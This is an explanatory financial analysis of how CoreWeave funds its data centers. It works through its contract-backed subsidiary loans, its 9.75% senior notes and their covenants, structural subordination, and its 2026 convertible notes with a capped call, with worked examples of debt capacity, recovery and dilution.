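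The subsidiary still relies on CoreWeave's staff and software to supply the working capacity that Meta pays for. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the lenders would have to make sure that somebody kept the servers running. An investment-grade rating on the loan implies that the agencies thought this dependence was unlikely to cause serious problems, whether or not they considered CoreWeave itself a safe borrower.

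### How much debt a contract can support

Suppose a five-year contract leaves a subsidiary with $750 million a year after operating costs, and the lenders want a coverage ratio of at least 1.35. The most the subsidiary can pay them each year is:

$750 million ÷ 1.35 = $556 million

The other $194 million is a cushion, which goes to the parent if all is well. The size of the loan then depends on the interest rate. For equal payments at the end of each year, the formula is:

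Loan = annual payment × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 6% over five years, each dollar of annual payment supports $4.21 of debt, so the subsidiary can borrow about $2.34 billion. At 10%, each dollar supports only $3.79, so the loan falls by $234 million to about $2.11 billion, and CoreWeave has to find the difference elsewhere.

The coverage ratio matters even more than the interest rate in this example:

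| Coverage ratio | Annual debt service | Loan at 6% | Loan at 8% | Loan at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15, as in the March loan | $652 million | $2.75 billion | $2.60 billion | $2.47 billion |
| 1.35, as in the May loan | $556 million | $2.34 billion | $2.22 billion | $2.11 billion |

A customer like Meta lets CoreWeave borrow more, because lenders accept both a lower ratio of income to debt payments and a lower interest rate. In round figures close to the real terms, a contract with a strong customer supports $2.75 billion of debt (a ratio of 1.15 at 6% interest). A contract with a weaker customer and the same income on paper supports $2.22 billion (1.35 at 8%), about $530 million less. Actual loans would be somewhat smaller in both cases, because a subsidiary that borrowed right up to the minimum ratio would break its loan terms after one slightly disappointing quarter.

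Yang told Estrada that an extra one or two percentage points of interest "can completely break the business model" of companies like CoreWeave, but income from a single contract could still cover its loan payments after such an increase. If the rate on the $2.34 billion loan rose from 6% to 8%, annual payments would rise to $587 million and the coverage ratio would fall to 1.28. The subsidiary would breach a 1.35 minimum, but it would still have $163 million left over each year.

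His warning makes more sense for the company as a whole. Two more percentage points of interest on the $34.4 billion of debt that CoreWeave disclosed to bond buyers in April would cost $688 million a year, more than half of its 2025 net loss. The increase would come gradually, because much of the debt has a fixed rate.

### What a year's delay does

If the subsidiary has drawn the full $2.34 billion at 6% and the data center opens a year late, the subsidiary earns nothing in the first year. The unpaid interest of $140 million brings its debt to $2.48 billion. As with the backlog, the outcome depends on whether the customer agrees to extend the contract.

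| | Years of income left | Annual debt service | Coverage ratio | Cash needed to restore 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Five | $556 million | 1.35 | None |
| A year late, contract extended | Five | $589 million | 1.27 | $140 million |
| A year late, end date unchanged | Four | $716 million | 1.05 | $556 million |

If the customer extends the contract and the lenders extend the loan to match, the delay costs a year's interest. If the end date stays the same, the subsidiary has to repay a larger debt from four years of income. It could barely do so, with $34 million a year to spare instead of $194 million. Restoring the ratio to 1.35 would take a contribution of $556 million, equal to the debt service that the customer's first-year payments would have covered.

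That would normally be the parent. It might have to act even sooner than the table suggests, because lenders normally expect interest in cash and the coverage test is based only on the past three months. If the period for drawing money ended while the site was still closed, there would be no income to count in the first test.

The staged draws protect lenders from some of this, since lenders can hold back money for servers that have no power. The subsidiary then owes less, but CoreWeave may already have paid for the chips or owe its suppliers for them. The period for drawing the loan can also run out. CoreWeave had only four and a half months to draw the May loan, so after a year's delay it could have still owed money for equipment but no longer been able to draw the loan to pay for it.

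CoreWeave's loan for OpenAI's capacity is an example of lenders adjusting to a change of plan. Latham & Watkins (2025), who represented the lenders, announced the $2.6 billion loan in July 2025. On 31 December, CoreWeave and the lenders changed parts of it in CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026). The amendment gives no reason, but a delay seems the most likely explanation. In November, CoreWeave had blamed a late data center for its lower revenue forecast, and the lenders now wanted monthly updates until May 2026, with confirmation from an on-site construction consultant if CoreWeave could get it.

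The lenders accepted new projections of what OpenAI would pay, based on a November 2025 financial model. From February 2026, the subsidiary's bills and receipts had to reach at least 85% of the projected amounts. The test compares bills from one three-month period with cash expected a year later, which suggests OpenAI has about a year to pay. The usual coverage test, with a minimum of 1.40, would begin only after 1 October 2027.

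In return, the lenders gained more control over changes to the OpenAI order. They also let the parent, CoreWeave, cover shortfalls with its own cash, which counts toward the 85% as if OpenAI had paid it. CoreWeave could do this as often as it liked until 28 October 2026, and since then it has been limited to three months out of any four. The subsidiary can therefore pass the test even when OpenAI is paying too little, as long as CoreWeave has cash to spare.

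## The senior notes: an unsecured claim on the whole company

The parent company, CoreWeave, supports its subsidiaries with cash that it raises partly by selling unsecured notes, such as the 9.75% issue of April 2026.

### Why CoreWeave borrows without collateral

In late March 2026 CoreWeave agreed to borrow against Meta's payments at about 5.9%, and ten days later it agreed to pay 9.75% on the senior notes. It needed the more expensive debt because lenders who rely on a contract finance only part of the spending the contract requires.

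The terms of the notes give an idea of how large the remainder can be. CoreWeave's *9.750% Senior Notes due 2031 Indenture* (2026), the contract that governs the notes, allows the parent to guarantee a subsidiary's loan of up to 90% of the collateral's value if a material part of the subsidiary's contracts is with investment-grade customers, and up to 75% otherwise. If the collateral cost $4 billion and is worth the same, the loan can be $3.6 billion or $3 billion, and CoreWeave has to find the other $400 million or $1 billion.

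The 9.75% rate is bearable because it applies only to the smaller part of the debt. In the stronger case, borrowing $3.6 billion at 5.9% and $400 million at 9.75% gives an average rate of about 6.3%.

CoreWeave also needs other funding because suppliers may expect payment before a subsidiary can draw its loan. Some costs, such as head-office salaries and interest on the parent's own debts, are not tied to any particular customer contract.

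CoreWeave could also use the money to repay older debts. The indenture lists a bank credit line, the subsidiaries' loans, financing from two equipment manufacturers, financing for software licenses from the storage company VAST Data, and the notes that CoreWeave sold in 2025. The credit line is the most natural choice, because CoreWeave can repay it and draw on it again. CoreWeave had earlier agreed with its banks to raise the line's limit from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion and extend it to November 2029.

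One older secured loan carried interest of 6 to 6.5 percentage points over its benchmark, so it probably cost about as much as the new notes. Repaying it with money from the new notes would barely change CoreWeave's interest bill but would release the chips and contracts pledged as collateral. Replacing the 2025 notes would only raise the bill, because their coupons are lower.

### Interest, guarantors and early repayment

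CoreWeave sold the notes at face value and pays interest on them every 1 April and 1 October, starting on 1 October 2026. A full year's interest on the $1.75 billion is about $171 million. The first payment, for the five and a half months from 14 April, was about $79 million. Unlike the principal of a contract-backed loan, the principal of the notes all falls due at once, on 1 October 2031.

Certain wholly owned subsidiaries of CoreWeave guarantee the notes. Future wholly owned American subsidiaries may also become guarantors if they guarantee CoreWeave's bank credit line. If CoreWeave fails to pay, noteholders can claim directly against each guarantor. They have no such claim against the subsidiaries that CoreWeave sets up to hold customer contracts and borrow against them, because the indenture exempts those subsidiaries from guaranteeing the notes.

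CoreWeave may repay the notes early at 104.875% of face value from 1 October 2028, 102.438% from 1 October 2029, and face value from 1 October 2030. It must also pay the interest that has built up since the last payment.

If CoreWeave redeems the notes before 1 October 2028, it has to pay a make-whole premium on top of face value. The calculation starts with what holders would have received if CoreWeave had waited until that date, which is the 104.875% redemption price plus all the interest up to then. CoreWeave discounts those payments to their present value using the yield on US government debt plus half a percentage point. The premium is the amount by which that present value exceeds face value, with a minimum of 1%.

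Suppose CoreWeave repays a $1,000 note on 1 October 2027, when the government yield is 4%. The holder would otherwise have received $48.75 in April 2028 and $1,097.50 in October 2028. Discounted at 4.5% a year, compounded twice a year, those payments are worth:

$48.75 ÷ 1.0225 + $1,097.50 ÷ 1.0225² = about $1,097

So the premium is about $97, nearly a full year's interest. Separately, CoreWeave may use money raised by selling shares to repay up to 40% of the original notes before October 2028, at 109.75% of face value. It must do so within 180 days of the share sale and leave enough of the notes outstanding.

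These rights favor CoreWeave. If it becomes a safer borrower, it can replace the 9.75% notes with cheaper debt, so buyers have little reason to pay much more than the early repayment price. Holders still bear the loss if the notes fall in value because CoreWeave becomes a riskier borrower.

### Protection in a takeover

Noteholders can make CoreWeave buy back their notes at 101% of face value, plus interest, if control of the company changes and the notes' credit rating is still too low 60 days after the deal closes. Control changes if someone other than CoreWeave's own management gains more than half the votes, or if CoreWeave sells nearly all its assets to a buyer that its management does not control. The rating is too low if the notes lack at least a BB+ from S&P or a Ba1 from Moody's, the level just below investment grade.

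The rating condition means the right applies only to takeovers that leave the notes clearly below investment grade. If a much stronger company bought CoreWeave and either agency raised the notes to investment grade, holders could not sell them back at 101%. They would probably not mind, because the notes would likely trade above that price. The right matters more if the buyer finances the takeover by adding a lot of debt to CoreWeave, although CoreWeave or the buyer would then need the cash to buy back the notes.

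### Eight kinds of act that CoreWeave agreed to limit

An unsecured lender has no assets to seize, so it relies on promises about how the borrower will behave. These promises are called covenants. When it completed the sale, CoreWeave listed eight kinds of act that the indenture restricts:

- borrowing more, guaranteeing other debts or issuing certain preferred shares
- paying dividends or making certain other payments, such as share buybacks
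- pledging certain assets to secure debts
- making certain investments
- selling certain assets
- dealing with affiliates, such as companies under common control
- merging, or selling all or nearly all of its assets
- reclassifying subsidiaries as "unrestricted", which puts them outside most of these limits

The limits apply only when CoreWeave does one of these things. Unlike its subsidiaries under their secured loans, it doesn't have to maintain a minimum ratio of income to debt payments. If its business deteriorated badly, CoreWeave could still avoid breaking a promise to noteholders, provided it kept paying interest.

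The covenants also have large exceptions. Dealings with affiliates are exempt if they are worth less than $517 million or 10% of annual EBITDA, whichever is greater. CoreWeave may sell assets worth $775 million or 15% of EBITDA each year, whichever is greater, before the rules on asset sales apply. Three subsidiaries were unrestricted from the first day. Some of the covenants will end if two of the three main rating agencies raise the notes to investment grade.

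Noteholders can treat the notes as in default if CoreWeave is more than 30 days late on an interest payment or fails to repay principal on time. They can also do so if CoreWeave has failed to repay another debt at its final maturity, or if the lenders of that debt have demanded early repayment. The other debt must be at least $200 million or 5% of EBITDA, whichever is greater.

This last protection covers the parent's own debts and the debts it guarantees, but it appears to leave out loans to contract-holding subsidiaries that the parent does not guarantee. If lenders demanded early repayment of the May 2026 loan, which the parent guarantees in full, noteholders could probably do the same. If lenders demanded early repayment of the March loan, which the parent guarantees only against specified "bad acts", noteholders might be unable to demand their own money back even as those lenders took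 over Meta's contracts.

### How much secured debt can come first

The indenture sets no fixed ceiling on the debt that CoreWeave can secure on customer contracts and chips. CoreWeave and its restricted subsidiaries may generally borrow more if their total debt minus cash would be no more than six times EBITDA. Whether this rule limits their borrowing depends on how CoreWeave measures EBITDA.

Six times CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA for 2025 is about $18.6 billion, less than the company owed at the end of that year. But the indenture's definition of EBITDA allows a higher figure. CoreWeave may add the profit it expects within 24 months of signing a contract, as long as it also counts the debt needed to serve that contract. It may also add the growth in customers' advance payments and exclude new data centers' losses for up to two years.

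The projection CoreWeave gave bond buyers in April put EBITDA at $16.1 billion and seems to use much the same method. At six times that figure, the limit would be about $97 billion before subtracting cash, compared with the $53.5 billion of debt in the projection.

Even if CoreWeave is over the limit, it may still borrow under a list of exceptions. These are the most important ones for secured debt:

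| Kind of debt | Limit |
|---|---|
| Loans to buy equipment, secured only on that equipment | The purchase price plus expenses, with no overall cap |
| Loans to a separate subsidiary whose lenders can generally claim only on the assets they financed | None |
| Parent guarantees of subsidiaries' loans | 90% or 75% of the collateral's value, with no overall cap |
| Parent guarantees of loans for OpenAI's contracts | $7 billion, with similar limits on each loan |
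| Bank credit and similar debt secured on assets of the parent and guarantors | $5.116 billion, or a year's EBITDA if greater |
| Other secured debt of any kind | $1.292 billion, or 25% of EBITDA if greater |

The $5.116 billion limit matters most to noteholders because it concerns the assets they have a direct claim on. It would rise to about $16 billion if CoreWeave could count all the EBITDA in its April projection. CoreWeave also decides what the collateral behind a guaranteed loan is worth, as long as it does so in good faith. It may choose which exception a debt falls under and later move the debt to another.

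Noteholders had some reason to accept such loose terms. A new secured loan normally comes with a new customer contract, and CoreWeave can't earn the money to repay the notes in 2031 unless it buys the chips its customers have ordered. A strict cap on secured debt might have prevented those purchases. The 75% and 90% limits should also leave some value in each subsidiary for the parent, but that value depends on CoreWeave's own estimate and could disappear if chips lost value faster than the subsidiary repaid its loan.

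### Structural subordination

Noteholders would often be paid after CoreWeave's other lenders even if nobody held any collateral. This is because of structural subordination, which means that a parent company's creditors can reach a subsidiary's assets only after the subsidiary has paid its own creditors.

This is separate from a lack of collateral, which matters between creditors of the same company, such as the parent's noteholders and a bank to which the parent has pledged its servers. If the servers don't cover the bank's loan, the bank shares the parent's other assets with noteholders in proportion to what each is still owed.

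Structural subordination affects how creditors of different companies in a group rank against each other. Noteholders have a claim on the parent. The parent is an owner of any subsidiary that holds customer contracts, and a company's owners are paid only after its creditors. A supplier that sold cables to such a subsidiary on credit would therefore collect from the subsidiary's assets before any noteholder, even though the supplier has no collateral either.

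A guarantee from the subsidiary would remove this disadvantage by making noteholders its creditors too, but CoreWeave's contract-holding subsidiaries do not have to give one. When CoreWeave moves a customer contract into a new subsidiary of this kind, that subsidiary's creditors rank ahead of noteholders in any claim on the customer's payments. CoreWeave can do this with any part of the April Meta order that it has not yet pledged.

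Suppose a subsidiary owes $80 million to its own lenders and has no other creditors. If it fails and its assets sell for $70 million, the lenders take all of it and the parent's noteholders get nothing from the subsidiary. If the assets sell for $95 million, the lenders take $80 million and the remaining $15 million goes to the parent.

How much noteholders recover also depends on the parent's other assets and its debts. Suppose the parent has $30 million of other assets, all unpledged, and its only debt is the $60 million it owes noteholders.

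| Subsidiary's assets fetch | Parent's guarantee of the loan | Subsidiary's lenders receive | Noteholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 million | Makes no difference | $80 million | $45 million (75%) |
| $70 million | None | $70 million | $30 million (50%) |
| $70 million | Full | $74.3 million | $25.7 million (43%) |

The fall from $95 million to $70 million costs the subsidiary's lenders at most an eighth of their money, while noteholders lose the entire $15 million that would have gone to the parent, a quarter of what they are owed.

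If the parent fully guarantees the subsidiary's debt, noteholders lose more. The subsidiary's lenders can then claim their missing $10 million from the parent, and they share the parent's $30 million with noteholders in proportion to what each is owed. The guarantee on CoreWeave's May loan works this way, making that loan safer partly at the noteholders' expense.

### Credit ratings at issue

S&P rated the April notes B, five notches below investment grade and one below its B+ rating of CoreWeave itself, according to AllMind's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed*. Moody's had rated the March loan the equivalent of eight notches above the April notes.

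S&P rates the notes one notch below the company because it expects unsecured creditors to recover little in a default. When CoreWeave sold its first notes of this kind in May 2025, S&P's *CoreWeave Inc. Assigned B+ Issuer Credit Rating* estimated that holders would recover about 25% of what they were owed if the company defaulted. S&P kept the same gap in April 2026, probably for the same reason. Fitch did not rate the notes below the company in May 2025.

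S&P also changed its outlook on CoreWeave from stable to positive, a sign that it thought an upgrade had become more likely. AllMind reported that CoreWeave's revenue grew 168% in 2025. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave's shares and given the company preferential access to GPUs.

The same assessment shows why the rating remained low. In 2025, CoreWeave spent about $7.2 billion more cash than its business generated and covered most of the difference with debt. By S&P's measure, its debt nearly tripled in a year, from $10.6 billion to about $29.9 billion. S&P's total is roughly $8 billion higher than CoreWeave's own figure for the end of 2025, probably because S&P counts some leases as debt.

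### The price of coming last

CoreWeave pays about 3.85 percentage points more on the notes than on the fixed-rate part of the March loan. On $1.75 billion, that is about $67 million a year.

S&P's estimate of recovery gives a rough way to judge this premium. If holders recover 25% in a default, they lose 75%. The extra interest then covers their expected losses up to a yearly chance of default of about:

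3.85% ÷ 0.75 = 5.1%

This calculation treats the March loan as free of risk. It also assumes that investors want compensation only for their expected loss and none for uncertainty, which is unrealistic. Buyers of the notes therefore probably thought the chance of default was below 5% a year.

The lack of a claim on Meta seems to explain more of the premium than the lack of collateral does. Like the March loan, the May 2026 loan had collateral, but it cost 2.25 points more. This suggests that weaker customers account for more than half of the 3.85-point premium. Lower rank and the wait until 2031 for any principal account for roughly the other 1.6 points. The split is approximate because the May loan has a floating rate and CoreWeave arranged it a month after the notes.

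CoreWeave's earlier notes make a closer comparison, since they are also senior, unsecured and at a fixed rate.

| Notes | Sold | Amount | Coupon | Annual interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due 2030 | May 2025 | $2 billion | 9.25% | $185 million |
| Due 1 February 2031 | July 2025 | $1.75 billion | 9% | $158 million |
| Due 1 October 2031 | April 2026 | $1.75 billion | 9.75% | $171 million |

The notes added on 16 April raised the newest issue to $2.75 billion (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.75 Billion Notes Offerings*, 2026). Annual interest on the three issues then came to about $611 million, a fifth of CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA for 2025. The three issues rank equally with one another and with about $6.6 billion of convertible notes. If CoreWeave failed, holders of these unsecured notes, together worth roughly $13.1 billion at face value, would share whatever reached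 the parent and the guarantors.

CoreWeave sold the 9% notes and the first $1.75 billion of the 9.75% notes at face value, so the coupons are a fair measure of the return investors demanded each time. That return rose by three-quarters of a percentage point between July 2025 and April 2026, though the newer notes mature only eight months later. Meta's credit had lowered the cost of the March loan, but it did not lower the cost of the unsecured notes. General market conditions may explain some of the rise. Investors also had more reason to ask for a higher rate, because CoreWeave had just arranged another $8.5 billion of debt that would come ahead of the notes.

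## The convertible notes and the capped call

CoreWeave borrowed $4 billion through convertible notes at 1.75% in the same week that it agreed to pay 9.75% on its senior notes. The convertible notes raised more than twice as much as the senior notes, and they have the same rank and much the same guarantors. CoreWeave pays $70 million a year in interest on them, compared with the $390 million it would pay at 9.75%.

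Investors accepted $320 million a year less in interest on the convertible notes because each note gives them the right to exchange it for CoreWeave shares, which could be worth far more than the note. They had no reason to think the notes were safer.

### A bond plus an option

A convertible is an ordinary bond combined with a call option on the borrower's shares, as AIMA's *What are the Nuts and Bolts of Convertible Arbitrage?* (2006) explains. A call option is the right to buy shares at a fixed price, however high the market price goes. The holder pays that price by giving up the note. If the shares do badly, the holder keeps the note and collects interest and principal like any other lender.

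The yield on the senior notes gives a rough way to value the two parts. Each $1,000 convertible note pays $8.75 every six months for about six and a half years (13 half-years), and then $1,000. Discounted at 9.75% a year, or 4.875% per half-year, those payments are worth:

$8.75 × [1 − 1.04875^−13] ÷ 0.04875 + $1,000 ÷ 1.04875^13 = about $621

Buyers paid $1,000, so about $379 of that was for the option, or roughly $1.5 billion across the whole issue. The actual amount was probably somewhat higher, because the convertible notes mature a year later than the senior notes and restrict CoreWeave less, so without the option they would have had to yield more than 9.75%.

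Little of this cost appears in CoreWeave's reported interest. In its first-quarter report, CoreWeave (2026) gave an effective interest rate of 2% on an earlier convertible and 10% on its ordinary senior notes. The 2% covers the coupon and the costs of the sale but not the noteholders' option to convert. Shareholders bear the cost of that option, because they will own a smaller share of the company if it succeeds and noteholders convert. Accepting that dilution in return for lower interest payments suits CoreWeave, which spends cash much faster than it earns it.

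### Conversion and redemption

The notes mature on 1 October 2032. Each $1,000 note converts into 8.3612 shares, a conversion price of $119.60, which is 30% above the $92.00 closing price on 9 April. The whole issue converts into about 33.4 million shares.

Until 1 July 2032, holders may convert only in these circumstances:

- The shares closed at $155.48 or more, which is 130% of the conversion price, on at least 20 of the last 30 trading days of the previous quarter.
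- For ten trading days in a row, the notes traded at less than 98% of the value of the shares they convert into.
- CoreWeave has called the notes for early redemption.
- Certain corporate events have occurred, which in convertibles usually include a takeover.

From 1 July 2032 they may convert whenever they like, until two trading days before maturity.

These limits do holders little harm. A note with years left to run is normally worth more than the shares it converts into, because its holder can still gain if the shares rise and has a claim to $1,000 if they fall. A holder who wants to take a profit would therefore do better to sell the note than to convert it. The second condition covers the unusual case in which the market price of the notes drops too low for selling to be the better choice.

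CoreWeave may settle conversions in cash, shares or a mixture. It warned in its first-quarter report that early conversions could drain its cash unless it chose to settle entirely in shares. Even if nobody converted, it might have to reclassify the notes as debt due within a year. CoreWeave can avoid the cash payments by settling in shares, so the reclassification seems the more likely problem.

CoreWeave cannot redeem the notes before 8 October 2029. From then on, it may repay them at face value plus interest, but only if the shares have closed at $155.48 or more on at least 20 of the previous 30 trading days. At that price each note converts into $1,300 of shares, so a sensible holder would convert rather than accept the $1,000 face value. CoreWeave would therefore use this right to force holders to convert, which would end the interest payments and cut short their option.

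Holders who convert after a redemption notice or a takeover may receive extra shares to compensate for that lost time. Including those extra shares, each note can convert into at most 10.8695 shares, or 43.478 million across all the notes. That is how many shares $4 billion would have bought at the 9 April price of $92, so holders can't receive more shares than if they had bought them that day, apart from adjustments for events such as share splits.

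As lenders, convertible holders have fewer protections than senior noteholders. CoreWeave's summary of the convertible indenture describes limits on mergers and on selling the whole business, but none on borrowing, dividends or pledging assets. Convertible holders benefit from the senior notes' covenants only indirectly, while those notes are outstanding. In a takeover, convertible holders can usually demand repayment at 100% of face value, compared with 101% for senior noteholders, although the convertible holders' right does not depend on the notes' credit rating.

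Convertible noteholders may be better protected than senior noteholders if a subsidiary gets into trouble. Certain defaults by any "significant subsidiary" on a large enough debt can put the convertible notes in default too, after notice and 30 days to fix the problem. Holders of 30% of the notes can then demand immediate repayment. A default on the March loan might not trigger the senior notes' equivalent clause, so convertible holders could be able to demand their money first, depending on how the indenture defines a significant subsidiary.

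### What CoreWeave bought from the banks

CoreWeave spent $492 million of the proceeds on a capped call, an option covering the same 33.4 million shares. It bought the option from Bank of Nova Scotia, Barclays, Citibank, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley and Toronto-Dominion. If the shares are above $119.60 when the notes mature, the banks owe CoreWeave the difference, up to a share price of $230. They would pay at most $110.40 a share, or about $3.69 billion.

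Noteholders are not part of the capped call. They receive the full value of their shares at any share price, and CoreWeave uses the banks' payments to offset the part of that value above the notes' face value.

Noteholders paid about $45 per share for their option, by the rough estimate above, and CoreWeave paid the banks about $15 per share for the capped one. The capped option cost less because much of the value of an option on a volatile share comes from the small chance of a very high price. CoreWeave's option doesn't cover gains above the cap, which noteholders keep.

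CoreWeave received $3,940 million for the notes after the banks' discount, and had about $3,448 million left after paying for the capped call. The similar figure of $3,447.5 million in its pricing announcement (CoreWeave, 2026) is the amount it would have received before paying for the capped call if the banks had not used their option to buy another $500 million of notes. CoreWeave repaid the $1.5 billion it owed on its bank credit line in the same month, but that money could have come from anything it raised in April.

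The capped call cost more than the $452 million of interest that CoreWeave will pay over the life of the notes. With the notes and capped call combined, CoreWeave receives $3,448 million, pays $70 million a year and repays $4 billion in 2032. That is a cash cost of about 4.2% a year, less than the 5.9% fixed rate on the loan backed by Meta's contracts, as long as the shares finish at $230 or below.

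The convertible notes cost CoreWeave more as its share price rises above $230. If it had instead raised the same $3,448 million with ordinary notes at 9.75%, paid $70 million a year and let the rest of the interest build up, it would owe about $5.8 billion in October 2032. The convertible notes will cost more than that only if the shares finish above about $283, roughly three times their April price. That doesn't make the notes a bargain for shareholders, who gave up an option that investors were willing to pay about $1.5 billion for.

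CoreWeave's other creditors have less reason to like the capped call, which cost $492 million. It pays out only when the share price is high, so it would give them nothing if the company failed. When the share price is high, CoreWeave is unlikely to have trouble paying its debts anyway.

### Four share prices at maturity

Suppose that every holder waits until October 2032 and then takes whichever is worth more, the shares or the $1,000.

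| Share price | Value of the shares per $1,000 note | Holders receive in total | Banks pay CoreWeave | Net cost to CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | $351 | $4.00 billion | Nothing | $4.00 billion |
| $92 | $769 | $4.00 billion | Nothing | $4.00 billion |
| $180 | $1,505 | $6.02 billion | $2.02 billion | $4.00 billion |
| $300 | $2,508 | $10.03 billion | $3.69 billion | $6.34 billion |

If the shares were at $42, close to CoreWeave's IPO price of $40, noteholders would not convert, and CoreWeave would have to repay the $4 billion in cash or borrow it again. It would probably be a bad time to borrow, because whatever had pushed the shares down that far would worry lenders too.

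The result at $92 is the same. The share price would be unchanged after six and a half years, and investors would have earned 1.75% a year from a company with a junk rating. But CoreWeave would be a stronger borrower than at $42 and could more easily refinance the debt or sell new shares to repay it.

At a share price of $180, holders are owed $2.02 billion more than the notes' $4 billion face value, and the banks cover all of that excess. CoreWeave still has to settle the $4 billion itself. If it has the cash, it can pay that part in cash and the excess in shares the banks supply, so the total number of shares doesn't rise.

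At a share price of $300, the banks pay only up to the cap. That leaves $70 a share uncovered on 33.4 million shares, or about $2.34 billion, which CoreWeave could pay by issuing about 7.8 million new shares.

### How much dilution is possible

At the end of April 2026, CoreWeave had about 545.6 million shares of all classes. Issuing all 33.4 million shares under the notes would add 6.1% to that number, and issuing the maximum of 43.478 million would add 8.0%. The 7.8 million shares in the $300 example would add 1.4%.

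The lower figure assumes that CoreWeave has $4 billion in cash to repay the face value. If it has no cash to spare and the shares are at $180, it would hand over all 33.4 million shares and get about 11.2 million back from the banks. Its share count would rise by a net 22.2 million, or 4.1%. Shareholders would own less of the company, but CoreWeave would have paid off $4 billion of debt without using cash, which its remaining creditors would prefer.

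In April 2026, CoreWeave paid off a much smaller debt entirely in shares, at $106.61 each. The debt was $172 million of convertible promissory notes that it had issued to the former owners of a company it acquired.

CoreWeave could also have sold shares instead of the convertible. Raising $4 billion at $92 would have taken 43.5 million new shares, about 10 million more than the convertible would create at its initial rate. CoreWeave did sell some shares outright, about 23 million in January at $87.20 and about 9 million in April at $109. Selling shares dilutes existing shareholders whatever happens next, but CoreWeave never has to repay the money. The convertible dilutes them less, and possibly not at all, but CoreWeave has to repay the $4 billion if the shares do badly.

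### Buying the notes and selling the shares

Many convertibles go to hedge funds that practice convertible arbitrage. They buy the notes and at the same time sell the shares short, borrowing shares to sell and buying them back later. A buyer of CoreWeave's convertible therefore does not have to believe that its shares will rise.

The number of shares to short depends on how much the note's price moves with the share price, a measure called delta. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, gives the example of a $1,000 convertible that gains about 0.25% for every 1% rise in the shares. A fund that buys it would short about $250 of shares, so that gains and losses on the two positions would roughly cancel out when the share price moves slightly.

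Suppose a $1,000 CoreWeave note gains or loses about $5 for each $1 move in the shares. A fund would short five shares, worth $460 at the April price, for each note it holds. If the shares rise by $10, the fund loses $50 on them, but the note might gain $51, because its price becomes more sensitive to the share price as conversion becomes more likely. If the shares fall by $10, the fund gains $50 on them and the note might lose only $49. The fund makes a small profit either way, then adjusts the number of shares it is short before the next move.

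The option loses value as time passes, so the fund needs the shares to move enough to make up for that loss. It gains most if the shares turn out more volatile than the price of the notes implied, or if the notes were underpriced when sold. A hedged buyer may therefore prefer a volatile company, whereas an ordinary lender would usually charge such a company more interest. This helps explain how CoreWeave could borrow at 1.75%.

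Fidelity describes a hedged holder as still exposed to the company's credit and to changes in the note's sensitivity. But the short position would reduce the loss if CoreWeave defaulted. If its shares became worthless and noteholders recovered 25% of face value, as S&P estimated for CoreWeave's first senior notes, an unhedged holder would lose $750 per note. A fund that had kept five shares short per note would gain $460 on them, reducing its loss to $290. In practice, it would probably have bought back some of those shares as the price fell, and so gained less.

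These funds matter to companies that want to sell convertibles. In research summarized by HKUST (2011), a one-standard-deviation increase in money flowing into hedge funds raised the supply of capital to convertible issuers by 38.6%. Because arbitrage funds hedge by shorting the issuer's shares, the researchers also studied the three weeks in autumn 2008 when US regulators banned short selling of some shares.

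### Pressure on the share price

If every buyer of CoreWeave's notes had shorted five shares per note, they would have sold 20 million shares, worth about $1.8 billion, within a few days. Sales on that scale can lower the share price even without bad news about the company.

Duca, Dutordoir and colleagues (2010), in *Why Are Convertible Bond Announcements Associated with Increasingly Negative Abnormal Stock Returns?*, studied this effect using 1,436 American convertibles. They measured how far each company's shares moved beyond what the overall market would explain. By this measure, shares fell by an average of 1.69% for convertibles announced between 1984 and 1999, when most buyers simply held them, and 4.59% for those announced from 2000 to September 2008, when arbitrage funds dominated the convertible market.

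The difference between the two periods disappeared once the researchers accounted for short selling by arbitrage funds. Share prices also partly recovered soon after the later sales, as expected if the short selling had lowered them only temporarily. The average fall grew to 9.12% between the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the end of 2009, when arbitrage funds had largely withdrawn. Duca and colleagues attribute the larger fall to companies selling their convertibles at very large discounts because they had few other ways to raise money.

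CoreWeave's sale resembles those most exposed to pressure from short selling. The company sold the notes under Rule 144A and set their terms on the day it announced the sale, so any short selling would have come at almost the same time as the news. CoreWeave also announced the Meta order that day, so an outsider can't separate the order's effect on the share price from the sale's.

The banks that sold the capped call will owe CoreWeave money if the shares rise, so they protect themselves by buying shares or equivalent derivatives. CoreWeave warned that this buying, around the time it priced the notes, could raise the share price or reduce a fall. The buying was probably smaller than the funds' selling, because an option with a cap responds less to the share price than one without.

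The banks will also trade during the life of the notes, especially in the last 25 trading days before maturity, when they settle the capped call. If the shares are close to $119.60 in September 2032, this trading could affect whether converting is worthwhile. CoreWeave told investors that the trading could move the share price in either direction and affect what noteholders receive.

### The earlier convertible of December 2025

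The April notes closely resembled a deal from four months earlier. On 11 December 2025, CoreWeave (2025) completed the sale of $2,587.5 million of convertible notes due in December 2031, also with a coupon of 1.75%. According to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2.6 billion convertible senior notes offering*, the total included about $338 million from the banks' option, which they exercised in full, and CoreWeave bought capped calls in that deal too.

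| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $2,587.5 million | $4,000 million |
| Coupon | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Annual interest | $45 million | $70 million |
| Maturity | December 2031 | 1 October 2032 |

The coupon is only part of what a convertible costs the company that issues it. A company can hold the coupon down by making the conversion option more generous, for example with a lower conversion price, and an option on a volatile share is worth more to begin with. CoreWeave's coupon could therefore have stayed the same even if investors saw the company as riskier in April, when it had to pay more on its new ordinary notes than in July 2025.

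The December notes appear to have a lower conversion price than the April notes. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave counted about 26 million shares that it could have to issue if its convertible debt were converted. Between one and two million of those were probably for the promissory notes it settled in April. That leaves about 24 million for the December notes, which implies a conversion price between $100 and $110. Together, the December and April notes could therefore convert into roughly 58 million shares at their initial rates, almost 11% of the shares outstanding in April, before any offset from the capped calls.

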